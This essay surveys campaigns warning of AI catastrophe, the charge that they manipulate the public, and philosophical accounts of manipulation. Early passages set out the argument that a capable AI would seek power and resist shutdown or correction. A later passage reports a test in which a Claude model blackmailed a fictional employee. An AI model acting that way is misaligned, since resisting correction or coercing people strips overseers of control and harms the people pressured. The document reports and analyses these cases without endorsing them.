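# Persuasion and Manipulation in Campaigns Warning of AI Catastrophe

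## Who warns the public of AI catastrophe, and why are they accused of manipulation?

Several campaign groups warn the public that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Most of them want governments to pause or ban work on the most capable systems. To win support, they buy adverts, publish books, march, collect signatures from scientists and celebrities, and talk openly about fear, grief and their children's future. A few activists have gone on hunger strike. Critics call much of this manipulation, while the campaigners answer that they are telling people a frightening truth.

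### The argument for AI catastrophe

The fear centres on superintelligence, AI that would outperform all humans at most kinds of thinking. AI companies are trying to build it, and they want systems that pursue goals because such systems are worth a lot of money. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, add that solving problems over long periods is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, so nobody will build a system that does one without the other. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and influence, and very hard to reach once somebody has switched the system off. A capable system would therefore have a reason to gather power and resist correction, whatever its goal. Developers do not know how to guarantee that the goal is one humanity could live with, and a system that out-thinks its makers would probably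 win a conflict with them. The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review this reasoning as the "Problem of Power-Seeking" and present its conclusion as conditional on certain assumptions.

Estimates of the danger vary widely. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments step in soon. According to the blogger Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in 2024, and over half gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, but it cites no survey to support this. The two reports could both be true, since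 a researcher can think the danger is real but distant.

### The groups and what they ask for

The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, makes the mildest public request. In 2023 it persuaded leading researchers and the heads of the big AI companies to sign a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no remedy. The center also helped draft SB 1047, a California bill. According to Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), the bill would have required safety tests and held large companies liable for harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

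The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the strongest models. By October 2025 it was calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories, along with the prince and Hinton, a Nobel laureate.

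Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to found PauseAI, a network of volunteers, in Utrecht in May 2023. PauseAI's *About Us* traces its growth from a first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels to chapters in more than a dozen countries. The group wants a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty and an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Under this proposal, developers could train a model more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee its safety. Every leading model has long been more powerful than GPT-4.

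Stop AI, a civil-disobedience group that targets AI companies in San Francisco, wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently and to destroy existing general-purpose models at or above GPT-4's level. Its members barricade company entrances and promise to stay nonviolent.

ControlAI, a British nonprofit, seeks an international ban on superintelligence. Its staff brief lawmakers one at a time and then ask them to back a campaign statement. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour report in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that 120 have done so. The group campaigns only on extinction, and it counts time its staff spend on job losses or autonomous weapons as a failure.

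MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, in 2025. They too want a treaty. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* outlines one in which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training and track the specialised chips it needs.

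### From experts to the public

For about a decade, the movement talked mostly to experts. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars to convince elite institutions that the danger deserved their attention. But the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the general public ranked extinction lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. Jeffrey Ladish, who left the AI company Anthropic and later founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, decided that there was already plenty of research but too few people to explain it.

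The campaigns of 2025 and 2026 targeted that wider audience. ControlAI estimates that Americans have seen its messages about 200 million times through paid adverts and unpaid posts, and with $50 million a year it would aim for about 2 billion. Several groups pay or train online creators. The documentary *The AI Doc*, released in cinemas in March 2026, follows its co-director Daniel Roher, an expectant father, as he asks researchers and company heads what sort of world his child will get. The film is a commercial production and also includes AI enthusiasts. But Ladish, Yudkowsky and other campaigners feature prominently, and some critics treat it as the movement's own work.

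Street protests about AI have grown, though they remain small by the standards of national politics. PauseAI (2026) described a London march of just over 300 people in February 2026 as the largest protest yet to focus specifically on AI. After an Anthropic employee's resignation post drew more than 100 million views in September, activists held a nationwide protest in the United States in October, which KQED covered in *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts attendance at a PauseAI rally on 21 November at around 1,000. Hundreds more marched through London on 5 December, though the organisers were also objecting to data centres.

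### The charge of manipulation

Critics say that the warnings are exaggerated, appeal to feelings instead of reasons, and serve hidden interests, and the same critic often makes all three claims.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, complains at length about exaggeration in Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, where she calls the film "misleading and manipulative". One of her examples is a test in which Anthropic's Claude model blackmailed a fictional employee. In the film, Roher asks whether anybody had taught the model to do that, and Ladish answers that it learned to on its own. Weiss-Blatt objects that Anthropic's researchers had pressed the model hard and worked through hundreds of prompts before they got the result. Both could be right, but a viewer who hears only Ladish will think the behaviour was more spontaneous than it was.

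The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* contains a smaller case. The institute's poll found that 5 percent of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced that "95% of Americans don’t want a race to superintelligence". If he got his figure by subtracting 5 from 100, he counted everyone without an opinion as an opponent.

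Scholars have made a version of this complaint too. Bareis and colleagues read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, gathered in September 2024, and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". Their finding bears on some of the academic literature around the warnings, and only indirectly on the adverts and films that came later.

Critics who accuse the film of exploiting feelings often cite Roher's wife's pregnancy. *‘The A.I. Doc’ Explores the Perils and the Promise of AI*, a review in Book and Film Globe, calls it an opportunistic way to "weaponize everyone’s emotional responses". Some communicators are open about appealing to emotion. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI danger, told an audience in Berkeley that stories of AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". His video about the blackmail test was failing until he replaced "blackmail" in the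 title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It went on to reach 10 million views, which Spartz attributes to that one word. The video's success is good evidence that alarm attracts viewers, but it doesn't show how carefully they thought while watching. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Ball thinks the problem goes beyond any single film or title because the AI industry has "groomed" the public for years to gasp on cue.

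Critics on both the right and the left accuse those who warn of AI catastrophe of hidden interests. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the firms they are meant to restrain, and the alleged method here was to frighten people into accepting regulation that start-ups could not bear. From the left, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argues that talk of extinction lets executives avoid answering for data centres and AI weapons. Weiss-Blatt turns to the nonprofits, writing that the Future of Life Institute gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, while the film presents the centre's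 co-founder Tristan Harris as a man between the camps. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that by September 2026 some of the movement's opponents were calling the warnings a bought "psyop", and also finds industry ties among the accusers.

Sacks and Lennard criticize companies and their executives. PauseAI and Stop AI are unlikely to be fronts for the industry, because they want to halt the work from which those companies hope to profit. Alexander adds that most of the researchers in the 2024 survey had no company affiliation, and that the company heads who now warn of extinction were giving the same warnings before they had companies. This is strong evidence against the idea that firms invented the fear to make money. It does not rebut Lennard's argument, because she thinks the distraction works whatever the executives believe. It also does not answer Weiss-Blatt's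 point about funding, since a viewer can reasonably want to know who has paid whom even if everything Harris says is true.

### The campaigners' reply

Campaigners reply that people who understate an alarming truth mislead the public. Miotti and colleagues give the example of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who once wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When a US senator asked whether he had jobs in mind, Altman did not correct him and went on to talk about employment. Even if Altman said nothing false, the senator could have misunderstood what he had meant. Miotti and colleagues think that worried experts do this constantly, and their advice is "Just tell the truth!"

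Soares makes a similar argument in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He says that SB 1047 would have required little more than annual safety reports from companies, and that politicians took it for an ordinary attempt to regulate an ordinary industry. When people who expect everyone to die ask only for reports, he says, listeners can often tell that something is off and find it "fishy". One of the bill's drafters drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly milder bill might have passed, and Soares concedes that the episode does not settle which of them was right.

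The reply works well as a defense of the warnings' content. A person who expects extinction but speaks only of "challenges" misrepresents what they think. In *March to Stop Superintelligence*, which collects pledges for a march on Washington, Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the claim in their book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and add "We do not mean that as hyperbole", so readers can hold them to the literal claim.

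The reply is weaker as a defence of tone or technique. Soares says that by courage he means what people say, not their demeanour, and a campaigner could calmly announce a 90 percent chance of extinction. Elsewhere in the essay, though, he advises speaking as if the threat were obvious and serious, because listeners take their cue from the speaker. A critic might call this manipulation, but it might also be simple honesty about how sure he is.

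### Persuasion, coercion, deception and manipulation

People call several different things "manipulation." Suppose a woman wants her brother to see a doctor about a mole on his back.

She could show him last summer's photographs, point out that the mole has changed shape, and explain what such a change can mean. That would be rational persuasion, which is influencing people by giving them reasons or evidence they can weigh.

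Or suppose he lives in her house and has nowhere else to go, and she says she will evict him by Friday unless he books an appointment. This is coercion, which means getting someone to act by force or by a threat that leaves no reasonable alternative.

She might tell him that a dermatologist friend saw the photographs and was horrified, when she has no such friend. This is deception, which means trying to make someone believe something the speaker thinks is false.

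Or she might wait until the evening after their uncle's funeral, when he is tired and raw, and say that their mother could not survive another one. Most people would call this manipulation, which is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable. That definition includes lying, but everyday speech has a separate word for lying partly because people can manipulate one another without saying anything false. Everything the sister says after the funeral may be true. The case is not clear-cut, because their mother's grief is a reason for him to see a doctor. Philosophers disagree about the exact definition of manipulation partly because of cases like this.

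Whether she manipulated him doesn't settle whether the mole is cancer. Likewise, a campaigner can give a true warning about AI manipulatively, or argue fairly for a false one by laying out the evidence and admitting the doubts. So even if Weiss-Blatt is right about every scene in *The AI Doc*, that doesn't refute the argument for AI catastrophe, and even if Yudkowsky is right about extinction, the film may still be manipulative. In *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the digital rights group Fight for the Future judges the warning separately from the people who give it. Its director, Evan Greer, says that the public cannot trust the "self-interested billionaires" who run AI companies but should believe them that the technology is dangerous.

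How fast a warning spreads does not show whether it is true. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, describes the "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible just because people keep encountering it. Lichtenberg notes that a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one.

Part of the manipulation charge is that campaigners exaggerate the danger. Whether they do depends on how great the danger is, so people who disagree about the danger of AI will disagree about this part of the charge even when they agree on everything the campaigners said and did.

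## How do philosophers tell manipulation from persuasion?

People often influence one another in ways that are neither rational persuasion nor coercion. They dress up for job interviews, sulk until they get their way, and pat worried colleagues on the shoulder. Sulking looks manipulative and the pat on the shoulder does not, but it is hard to say why. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, dates the first philosophical papers on manipulation to the 1970s, and philosophers still have no agreed definition.

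The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most philosophers' proposals into three groups. On the bypassing account, manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning. On the trickery account, the manipulator tries to induce a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention. On the pressure account, some manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion, such as making the target feel guilty or showing disapproval. Robert Noggle, who wrote the entry and revised it in March 2026, has defended a trickery account since 1996, so he takes a side in the dispute.

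Noggle separates two questions that people often treat as one. The identification question is which influences count as manipulation, and the evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong. A critic who calls a film manipulative usually means both that it manipulates its audience and that this is wrong. But somebody could agree with the first claim and still think the director was right to make the film that way.

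Philosophers test a definition of manipulation by looking for clear cases of manipulation that it leaves out and innocent acts that it includes. This works only if people agree about the cases. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) warn in *Online manipulation* that the intuitions in this literature may be shared only by philosophers from rich Western societies. A familiar case like nagging should therefore count for more than an ingenious one that only philosophers have thought about.

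### Bypassing reason

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning would leave out nearly all the manipulation people complain about in real life, because someone who gives in to a guilt trip has still thought about what to do. The definition would cover a subliminal advert that made people buy a Coke by flashing "Drink Coke" on a screen too briefly for anyone to notice. Almost everyone would call that manipulation, but subliminal adverts probably don't work this way.

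Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) give a less demanding definition. They define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This helps explain how a surgeon could manipulate a patient into agreeing to an operation by saying that 90 percent of patients survive it, rather than that 10 percent die. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when they hear the first version. The two versions state the same fact, and a patient who doesn't notice the effect of the wording can't allow for it.

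Guilt trips and nagging are the strongest counterexamples to this view. A parent whose teenager has asked for a new phone every evening for a month can see both the influence and its purpose. Such cases are also a problem for Radim Bělohrad, who holds that the manipulator's intentions must be hidden. Gregory Whitfield requires only that the manipulator could plausibly deny those intentions, but the teenager couldn't do that either.

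Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, makes the same objection using a television advert from Lyndon Johnson's 1964 presidential campaign in the United States. In the advert, a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and a voice insinuates that Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater, was likely to start a nuclear war. Anyone could see that the advert was trying to frighten voters away from Goldwater, but scholars still cite the "Daisy ad" as a standard example of political manipulation.

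A defender of the bypassing account could drop the secrecy requirement and count any non-rational influence as manipulation. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz similarly wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". This definition covers nagging and the Daisy ad, but it is too broad because it also covers a pat on the shoulder, a suit worn to an interview, and every appeal to feeling.

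### Why an appeal to emotion does not settle the matter

A photograph of a diseased lung can frighten a smoker who already knows all the statistics. Since it tells him nothing new, it affects him only through his feelings. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, describes such warnings as not obviously manipulative. One plausible explanation is that the smoker knew the facts without taking them in, and the fright brings his feelings into line with what he already believes.

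The Golden Rule works in a similar way. When a boy has teased a girl and his father asks, "How would you feel if she did that to you?", the father gets him to imagine being teased without telling him anything new about her. If that were manipulation, much of moral education would be too. Noggle adds the example of Churchill's wartime speeches, which were meant to stir people's emotions but which few would call manipulative for that reason alone.

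One response is to widen the idea of reason to include emotion. Many philosophers already doubt, for other reasons, that thinking and feeling are as separate as the older picture suggests. But widening reason doesn't define manipulation, because it doesn't distinguish emotional appeals that help people reason from those that lead them astray.

Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, goes further and claims that argument and other kinds of influence are often inseparable. For example, even a sentence as plain as "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a sneer, and the listener can tell which only from the speaker's manner. If manner counts as bypassing reason, Cohen points out, then all speech is manipulation.

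A reviewer who complains that *The AI Doc* plays on its audience's emotions hasn't yet shown that the film is manipulative, because honest warnings about real dangers play on emotions too. The reviewer also needs to explain what is wrong with the emotion or with how the film-makers produced it.

### Trickery

Noggle argued in 1996 that there are norms for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that a manipulator tries to make someone's state of mind fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it is inappropriate to the situation. Attention falls short if a person dwells on something that matters less to the choice at hand. On this account, lying is one of several kinds of trickery and aims to produce false beliefs.

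In 1995 the philosopher Claudia Mills described a manipulator as someone who knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones and is interested in reasons only as "causal levers". Anne Barnhill (2014) accepts most of Noggle's view but adds that the lapse must be of a kind that is typically against the target's own interest, or probably is in the circumstances. So if a campaigner exaggerates a real danger and frightens people into protecting themselves, Noggle has grounds to call it manipulation, but Barnhill may not.

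Iago manipulates Othello in the way the trickery account describes, by planting a handkerchief and dropping hints until Othello falsely believes his wife is unfaithful and becomes jealous. The account also explains why a smoking warning can be innocent while a melodrama is suspect. Noggle's test, which Cohen quotes, is whether the influencer is trying to "improve or degrade the target's decision-making situation". Fear of cigarettes improves the smoker's situation if it is roughly proportionate to the danger.

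Supporters of the account disagree about whose standards matter. For Noggle and Mills, a manipulator tries to induce a mental state that he regards as faulty, while Jason Hanna thinks the state must really be faulty. The difference matters a good deal when a campaigner sincerely expects extinction. Noggle also acknowledges the difficulty that dozens of people may work on a single campaign advert. They may not all agree about the danger.

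The trickery account is hardest to defend in cases where someone manipulates without tricking anyone. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines a bad cook called Mark who tells his wife, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." Mark is manipulating her even if he means it, in which case her belief about what he will do is true and her alarm fits the facts.

Cohen gives a subtler case, in which a shrewd beggar follows a family until they enter a shop that sells expensive chocolates. He asks for money when the father already has his hand in his pocket and his children are watching. The father gives. He often gives to charity and wants to set an example, and the beggar has told him nothing false. Cohen concludes that the father acted on his own values but was still a pawn. Noggle could reply that embarrassment took up too much of the father's attention, but the contrast between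 a box of chocolates and a hungry man seems worth attending to.

### Pressure

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a different kind of case in their 1986 book on informed consent. A doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if her patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it, but he agrees because he finds her intimidating and wants to stay on good terms. She hasn't persuaded him, but she hasn't coerced him either, because refusing would be awkward and difficult, but not overwhelmingly so.

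Faden and her colleagues classed such in-between cases as manipulation. In this view, influence ranges from merely giving reasons, which applies no pressure, to coercion, which applies overwhelming pressure. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver set the upper limit at incentives so strong that nobody could expect a rational person to resist them. The view easily accounts for nagging, peer pressure and Mark's lunch.

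Pressure cannot explain every case of manipulation, because Iago manipulates Othello without putting any pressure on him. Most supporters of the pressure account accept this and claim only that pressure short of coercion is one way to manipulate. They still need to narrow that claim, because a customer who threatens to take her business elsewhere puts pressure on a shopkeeper, and few people would call her manipulative. In a 1978 paper, Joel Rudinow proposed that pressure is manipulative only when somebody aims it at a supposed weakness in the target. By that test, the patient manipulates her doctor if she is counting on his timidity.

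Marcia Baron (2003) also recognised manipulation by pressure, but she was more interested in the character of the person applying it. She described manipulativeness as a vice of excess, the habit of trying too hard, or in the wrong ways, to steer other people. The opposite vice is steering too little, as when someone lets a drunk friend drive home for fear of interfering. Campaigners who accuse worried experts of keeping quiet about AI are in effect accusing them of this opposite vice.

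Baron's idea works better as a diagnosis than as a definition, because other kinds of influence, such as coercion, can also be excessive. A man who keeps offering sound arguments to a neighbour who has asked him to stop is guilty of excess, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this would not seem to be manipulation.

### Attempts at a single theory

Rudinow roughly defined manipulation as trickery or pressure, which is the simplest way to cover both Iago and the nagging teenager. This definition fits most of the familiar cases but doesn't explain why people use one word for two such different things.

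In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle tries to explain manipulation with what he calls the Mistake Account. He argues that all ordinary manipulation works by inducing a mistake. When the manipulator uses trickery, the mistake is a faulty belief, emotion or other state of mind. When he uses pressure, the mistake is akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgement. For example, a parent worn down by pressure buys a phone while still thinking that she shouldn't.

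That describes the parent well, but it probably doesn't describe some other people. Klenk describes a student, Taylor, who hates drinking but has found a cheap room in a hard-drinking fraternity in an expensive city. He drinks because he thinks he must to keep the room. If the room is worth it, Taylor has made no mistake, and Noggle would have to deny that the peer pressure manipulated him or find a mistake somewhere. Pressure often works by changing what it is sensible to do, and then it is hard to see why giving in must be irrational.

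On Massimo Renzo's (2025) account, a manipulator intentionally interferes with the target's ability to respond to reasons, so that she fails to do what she has reason to do, or does it for the wrong reason. This view is attractive because it allows for manipulation that leaves the target still reasoning. Iago, for example, needs Othello to think, and makes sure he has the wrong things to think about.

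But a person can have reason to act because of how the world is or because of the evidence she has, and these two kinds of reason can support different actions. Suppose AI is about to kill everyone, but a woman has seen no good evidence of it. A terrifying film might push her towards what the facts give her reason to do, while rushing her past the question of whether to believe in the threat. Renzo's definition is hard to apply to her without first deciding which kind of reason matters.

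In another of Cohen's cases, nobody obstructs anyone's reasoning. Gabby has no preference between two options, A and D. Daphne stands to gain if Gabby chooses D, so she plans to lead her there in steps. She gives Gabby fair arguments for B, then for moving from B to C, and finally from C to D. Every step is reasonable and Gabby is content with the result, but she never learns that there was a plan. Cohen built the case as an objection to Noggle, and it is at least as much of a problem for Renzo.

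Michael Klenk would call Daphne's plan manipulative if she chose her arguments only because they would work. On his negligence account, a manipulator picks a method of influence without caring whether it shows the target real reasons. Klenk identifies manipulation by this lack of care rather than by the harmful intention used in earlier theories, so he can treat Mark's threat, the peer pressure and a cafeteria manager's placement of salad at eye level as one phenomenon. He also includes a politician who cares nothing about the environment but gives voters excellent arguments for protecting it, only because those arguments win votes.

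This kind of manipulation can occur without anyone intending to mislead, so the account fits professional communicators well. Drew Spartz's video about AI danger took off after he changed "blackmail" to "murder" in its title. If he chose the word purely because the old title was failing, Klenk has grounds to call the change manipulative, even though Anthropic's paper contained the detail behind it. Klenk would not have those grounds if Spartz chose the word because he thought murder was the more important finding.

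The account counts as manipulation some acts that seem innocent. People smile at a clerk or pat a colleague's shoulder because it is friendly and because it helps, not because these gestures reveal reasons.

Klenk's view may also leave out some cases of manipulation. In another of Cohen's cases, Michael gives Rachel excellent advice to take a master's degree, and he plans to take one himself. Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he hides his plan by speaking in a flat, unenthusiastic voice. Cohen calls this manipulative. But Michael chose that voice so that Rachel would listen to the reasons for taking the degree, so on Klenk's view he should not count as manipulating her. Readers may disagree about who is right, and one case isn't enough to accept or reject a definition.

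### A concept without sharp edges

Cohen concludes from these failures that manipulation is a cluster concept, meaning that people apply it based on several features, none of which has to be present every time. Felicia Ackerman made a similar suggestion in 1995. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the metaphor of operating a person like a machine unites Cohen's cluster.

The metaphor fits better when the influencer intends to influence people in this way, gets inside their heads, exploits their psychological weaknesses or hides what he is doing. It also fits better when they don't want the effects, or when the influence is not what anyone would expect in the situation. An act with most of these features to a high degree is a clear case of manipulation, but the case is less clear when the features are few and faint, and there is no exact point at which manipulation begins.

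This explains the persistent disagreements over beggars and cafeterias. But it also means that Cohen can't give a firm verdict on cases in the middle of the range, where most campaign adverts are likely to fall. Jongepier and Klenk aren't troubled by imprecise boundaries. They adapt a remark by the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell that geologists study mountains even though nobody can define exactly what counts as one.

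Others settle for a rough definition. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) proposes that manipulation is influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. That sounds right, but a critic and a campaigner could both accept it and still disagree about what a thirty-second advert must do to respect that capacity.

In a later paper, Barnhill (2022) gives more practical advice for applied ethics. She suggests naming the particular feature that provoked the charge of manipulation and asking whether that kind of influence is objectionable. For example, a critic would say that an advert exaggerates the urgency, and its makers could respond to that criticism.

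Philosophers still disagree about how to tell manipulation from persuasion. *Manipulation*, by De Marco and Davies, introduces a debate in the *Journal of Practical Ethics* in which Noggle and Cohen each set out a theory and criticise the other's.

### One invented advert, tested on every account

In a hypothetical advert, a small girl lies asleep for thirty seconds while a clock ticks. A voice speaks one line, "The people building AI say it could kill her", and a campaign group's name appears on the screen.

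The line is fair but incomplete. The heads of the big AI companies did sign the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, but the advert leaves out how likely they think extinction is, how soon it might happen, and that many experts disagree with them.

| Account | Does the advert manipulate? | What the verdict turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing, as hidden influence | Mostly no | Viewers can see that the group wants to frighten them. The ticking may make the danger feel closer without their noticing why. |
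| Bypassing, as any non-rational influence | Yes | The child and the clock work through feeling, and only the spoken line offers evidence. Smoking warnings fail this test too. |
| Trickery | Depends on the danger | Whether the fear fits the threat, and whether the clock suggests a deadline that nobody has grounds for. On Noggle's version, the makers' own view of the danger decides. |
| Pressure | No | Nobody threatens the viewer with guilt or disapproval. A last line such as "What will you tell her you did?" would change the answer. |
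| Mistake Account | Depends on the danger | Whether viewers end up with a faulty belief or emotion, or act against their own better judgement. |
| Renzo's account | Depends on the makers' aim | Whether they meant to interfere with viewers' response to reasons, or to help viewers grasp a reason they had ignored. |
| Negligence account | Depends on how the makers chose | Yes if they picked the child and the clock only because such images grip people. No if they picked them to make the meaning of the line clear. |
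| Cluster concept | Somewhere in the middle | The advert plays on a tender spot and works on the viewer's mind, but its purpose is open and people expect adverts to do this. |

Two people could agree about everything this advert shows and says, yet disagree about whether it is manipulative. They might disagree about how dangerous AI is, or make different guesses about what the makers discussed when they chose the clock, which watching the advert again wouldn't settle.

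The hidden-influence view does not count the invented advert as manipulation, but that should not reassure its makers much, because the Daisy ad, its closest real relative, is also hard to condemn on that view. Both show a small child and the prospect of mass death, and both are open about their purpose. The invented advert is easier to defend in one respect, because it reports what identifiable people have said, which a viewer can look up, whereas the Daisy ad insinuated something about Goldwater.

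Small changes to the script matter more than the general style. If the voice said that the people building AI say it *will* kill her, the line would misreport the 2023 statement, and a maker who knew that would be lying. Replacing the clock with silence would remove the hint of a deadline but not the fear of death. The trickery and negligence accounts are the most useful here because the makers can use them to find specific things to check and change. From an objection to all non-rational influence, they would learn only that they should drop the child, the clock and probably the voice.

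Critics can mistake an unusual choice for evidence of manipulation. Suppose a man sees the advert and gives up his job to campaign for a pause. He may have done so simply because he believes the advert's line, but someone who finds his decision absurd may take it as proof that the advert manipulated him. Sarah Skwire made a similar complaint about two economists who had called various sales practices manipulative. She thought they were too quick to suspect manipulation whenever poorer people made choices that the economists would not have made.

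### When manipulation is wrong

Suppose everyone agreed that the advert was manipulative. It would still be an open question whether the group did wrong to show it.

Whether manipulation is always wrong wouldn't be an open question if "manipulation" just meant wrongful influence, as "murder" means wrongful killing. Allen Wood argues against using the word that way, because people cite manipulation to explain why some behaviour was wrong, and the explanation would be empty if the wrongness were already part of the definition. Wood also gives an example in which manipulation seems admirable. As Jongepier and Klenk retell it, a politician quiets a heckler by skilful manipulation when she could have had security guards remove him by force.

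Almost no philosopher thinks manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who could manipulate a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Letting the bomb go off rather than manipulating her looks like a mistake.

A more moderate view is that manipulation is always wrong to some extent ("pro tanto" wrong), but other considerations can outweigh this. On this view, the interrogator should still use manipulation, but it would have been better if a straightforward question had worked. A weaker view is that manipulation is only presumed to be wrong ("prima facie" wrong), and in some settings the presumption disappears. For example, a footballer who feints left and runs right does nothing wrong, and neither does a playwright who makes the audience cry.

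Baron (2014) combines the two. She presumes that manipulation is wrong, but allows that this presumption doesn't hold in some settings and that a strong enough reason can outweigh it where it does. If the invented advert is manipulative, on Baron's view its makers owe the public a justification, which they might have.

Cohen's *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* rejects even the presumption that manipulation is wrong. He argues that no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He also thinks manipulation does too much good to be bad by nature. He calls it a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and get past their insecurities when argument would only make things worse. For example, a host who flatters a shy guest a little to draw him out is being kind, even though this counts as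 manipulation in Cohen's broad sense of the word.

Cohen is surely right about the host, but his conclusion depends heavily on counting many harmless acts as manipulation. Someone who reserves the word for influence that people have reason to resent can agree with him about shy guests and still keep the presumption against manipulation everywhere else. In practice, the two positions differ over who must first justify their view. Baron would ask the makers of the advert to defend it, while Cohen would ask the critic to identify the deception or disrespect.

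Almost everyone thinks that manipulating people can be wrong even when it is for their own good, so harm to the target can't be the only thing that makes manipulation wrong. This weakens an obvious defence of campaigners against AI catastrophe, that they are trying to save the lives of the people they frighten. Officials who design "nudges", small changes in how they present a choice, have found that showing the benefits doesn't end the argument about manipulation.

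In a harder case from Noggle's encyclopedia entry, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. Most people would think the friend did the right thing on balance, but that an honest conversation would have been better if it could have worked. Renzo's explanation is that the friend imposed his purpose on her, however kind it was, and did not treat her as free to choose.

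*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two separate objections to manipulation. The first, from Kant's ethics, is that manipulation insults people's dignity and takes away their agency. The second, about welfare, is that people usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so a well-meaning manipulator is likely to choose badly for them.

The welfare argument is less convincing when the subject is AI, because a campaigner may well know more about the danger than the viewer. The viewer still knows more about what she is willing to give up to reduce it. The argument from dignity doesn't depend on who knows more.

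Campaigners also can't easily use the interrogator's excuse. He knows that there is a bomb, and manipulation is his only way to find it. The campaigners, by contrast, are asking the public to judge whether AI will cause a catastrophe and whether a pause would prevent one. A group that can afford an advert can usually afford to publish its evidence. If the evidence would persuade enough people in time, there is no need to manipulate them, and if it wouldn't, the campaigners have to consider whether the public has understood the evidence and disagreed.

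## Does sincere belief in the danger make an emotional appeal honest?

Campaigners accused of frightening people can answer that they are frightened themselves. They believe that AI may kill everyone, and by spreading their fear they pass on what they take to be the right reaction to the facts. The defence can be put as an argument:

1. To manipulate people is to try to give them a belief, emotion or pattern of attention that the manipulator himself thinks is faulty.
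2. The campaigner thinks that fear of AI catastrophe is warranted.
3. So a campaigner who makes people afraid of AI catastrophe does not manipulate them.

The definition in the first premise is a version of the trickery account. The second premise is probably true of most campaigners, since people rarely give up a job or go on hunger strike over a danger they think is imaginary. But the argument covers only fear of AI catastrophe, and a message can induce much more than that.

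Suppose a campaigner called Nora thinks the chance of a catastrophe is about one in three. She writes a leaflet with this figure under a photograph of an empty city. It frightens her neighbours about as much as she thinks it should, so by this argument her appeal is honest. In her next draft she changes "one in three" to "almost certain", because the real figure left most of the street unmoved. She is as sincere about the danger as before, but she is now trying to give her neighbours a belief she thinks is false and more fear than she thinks the odds justify.

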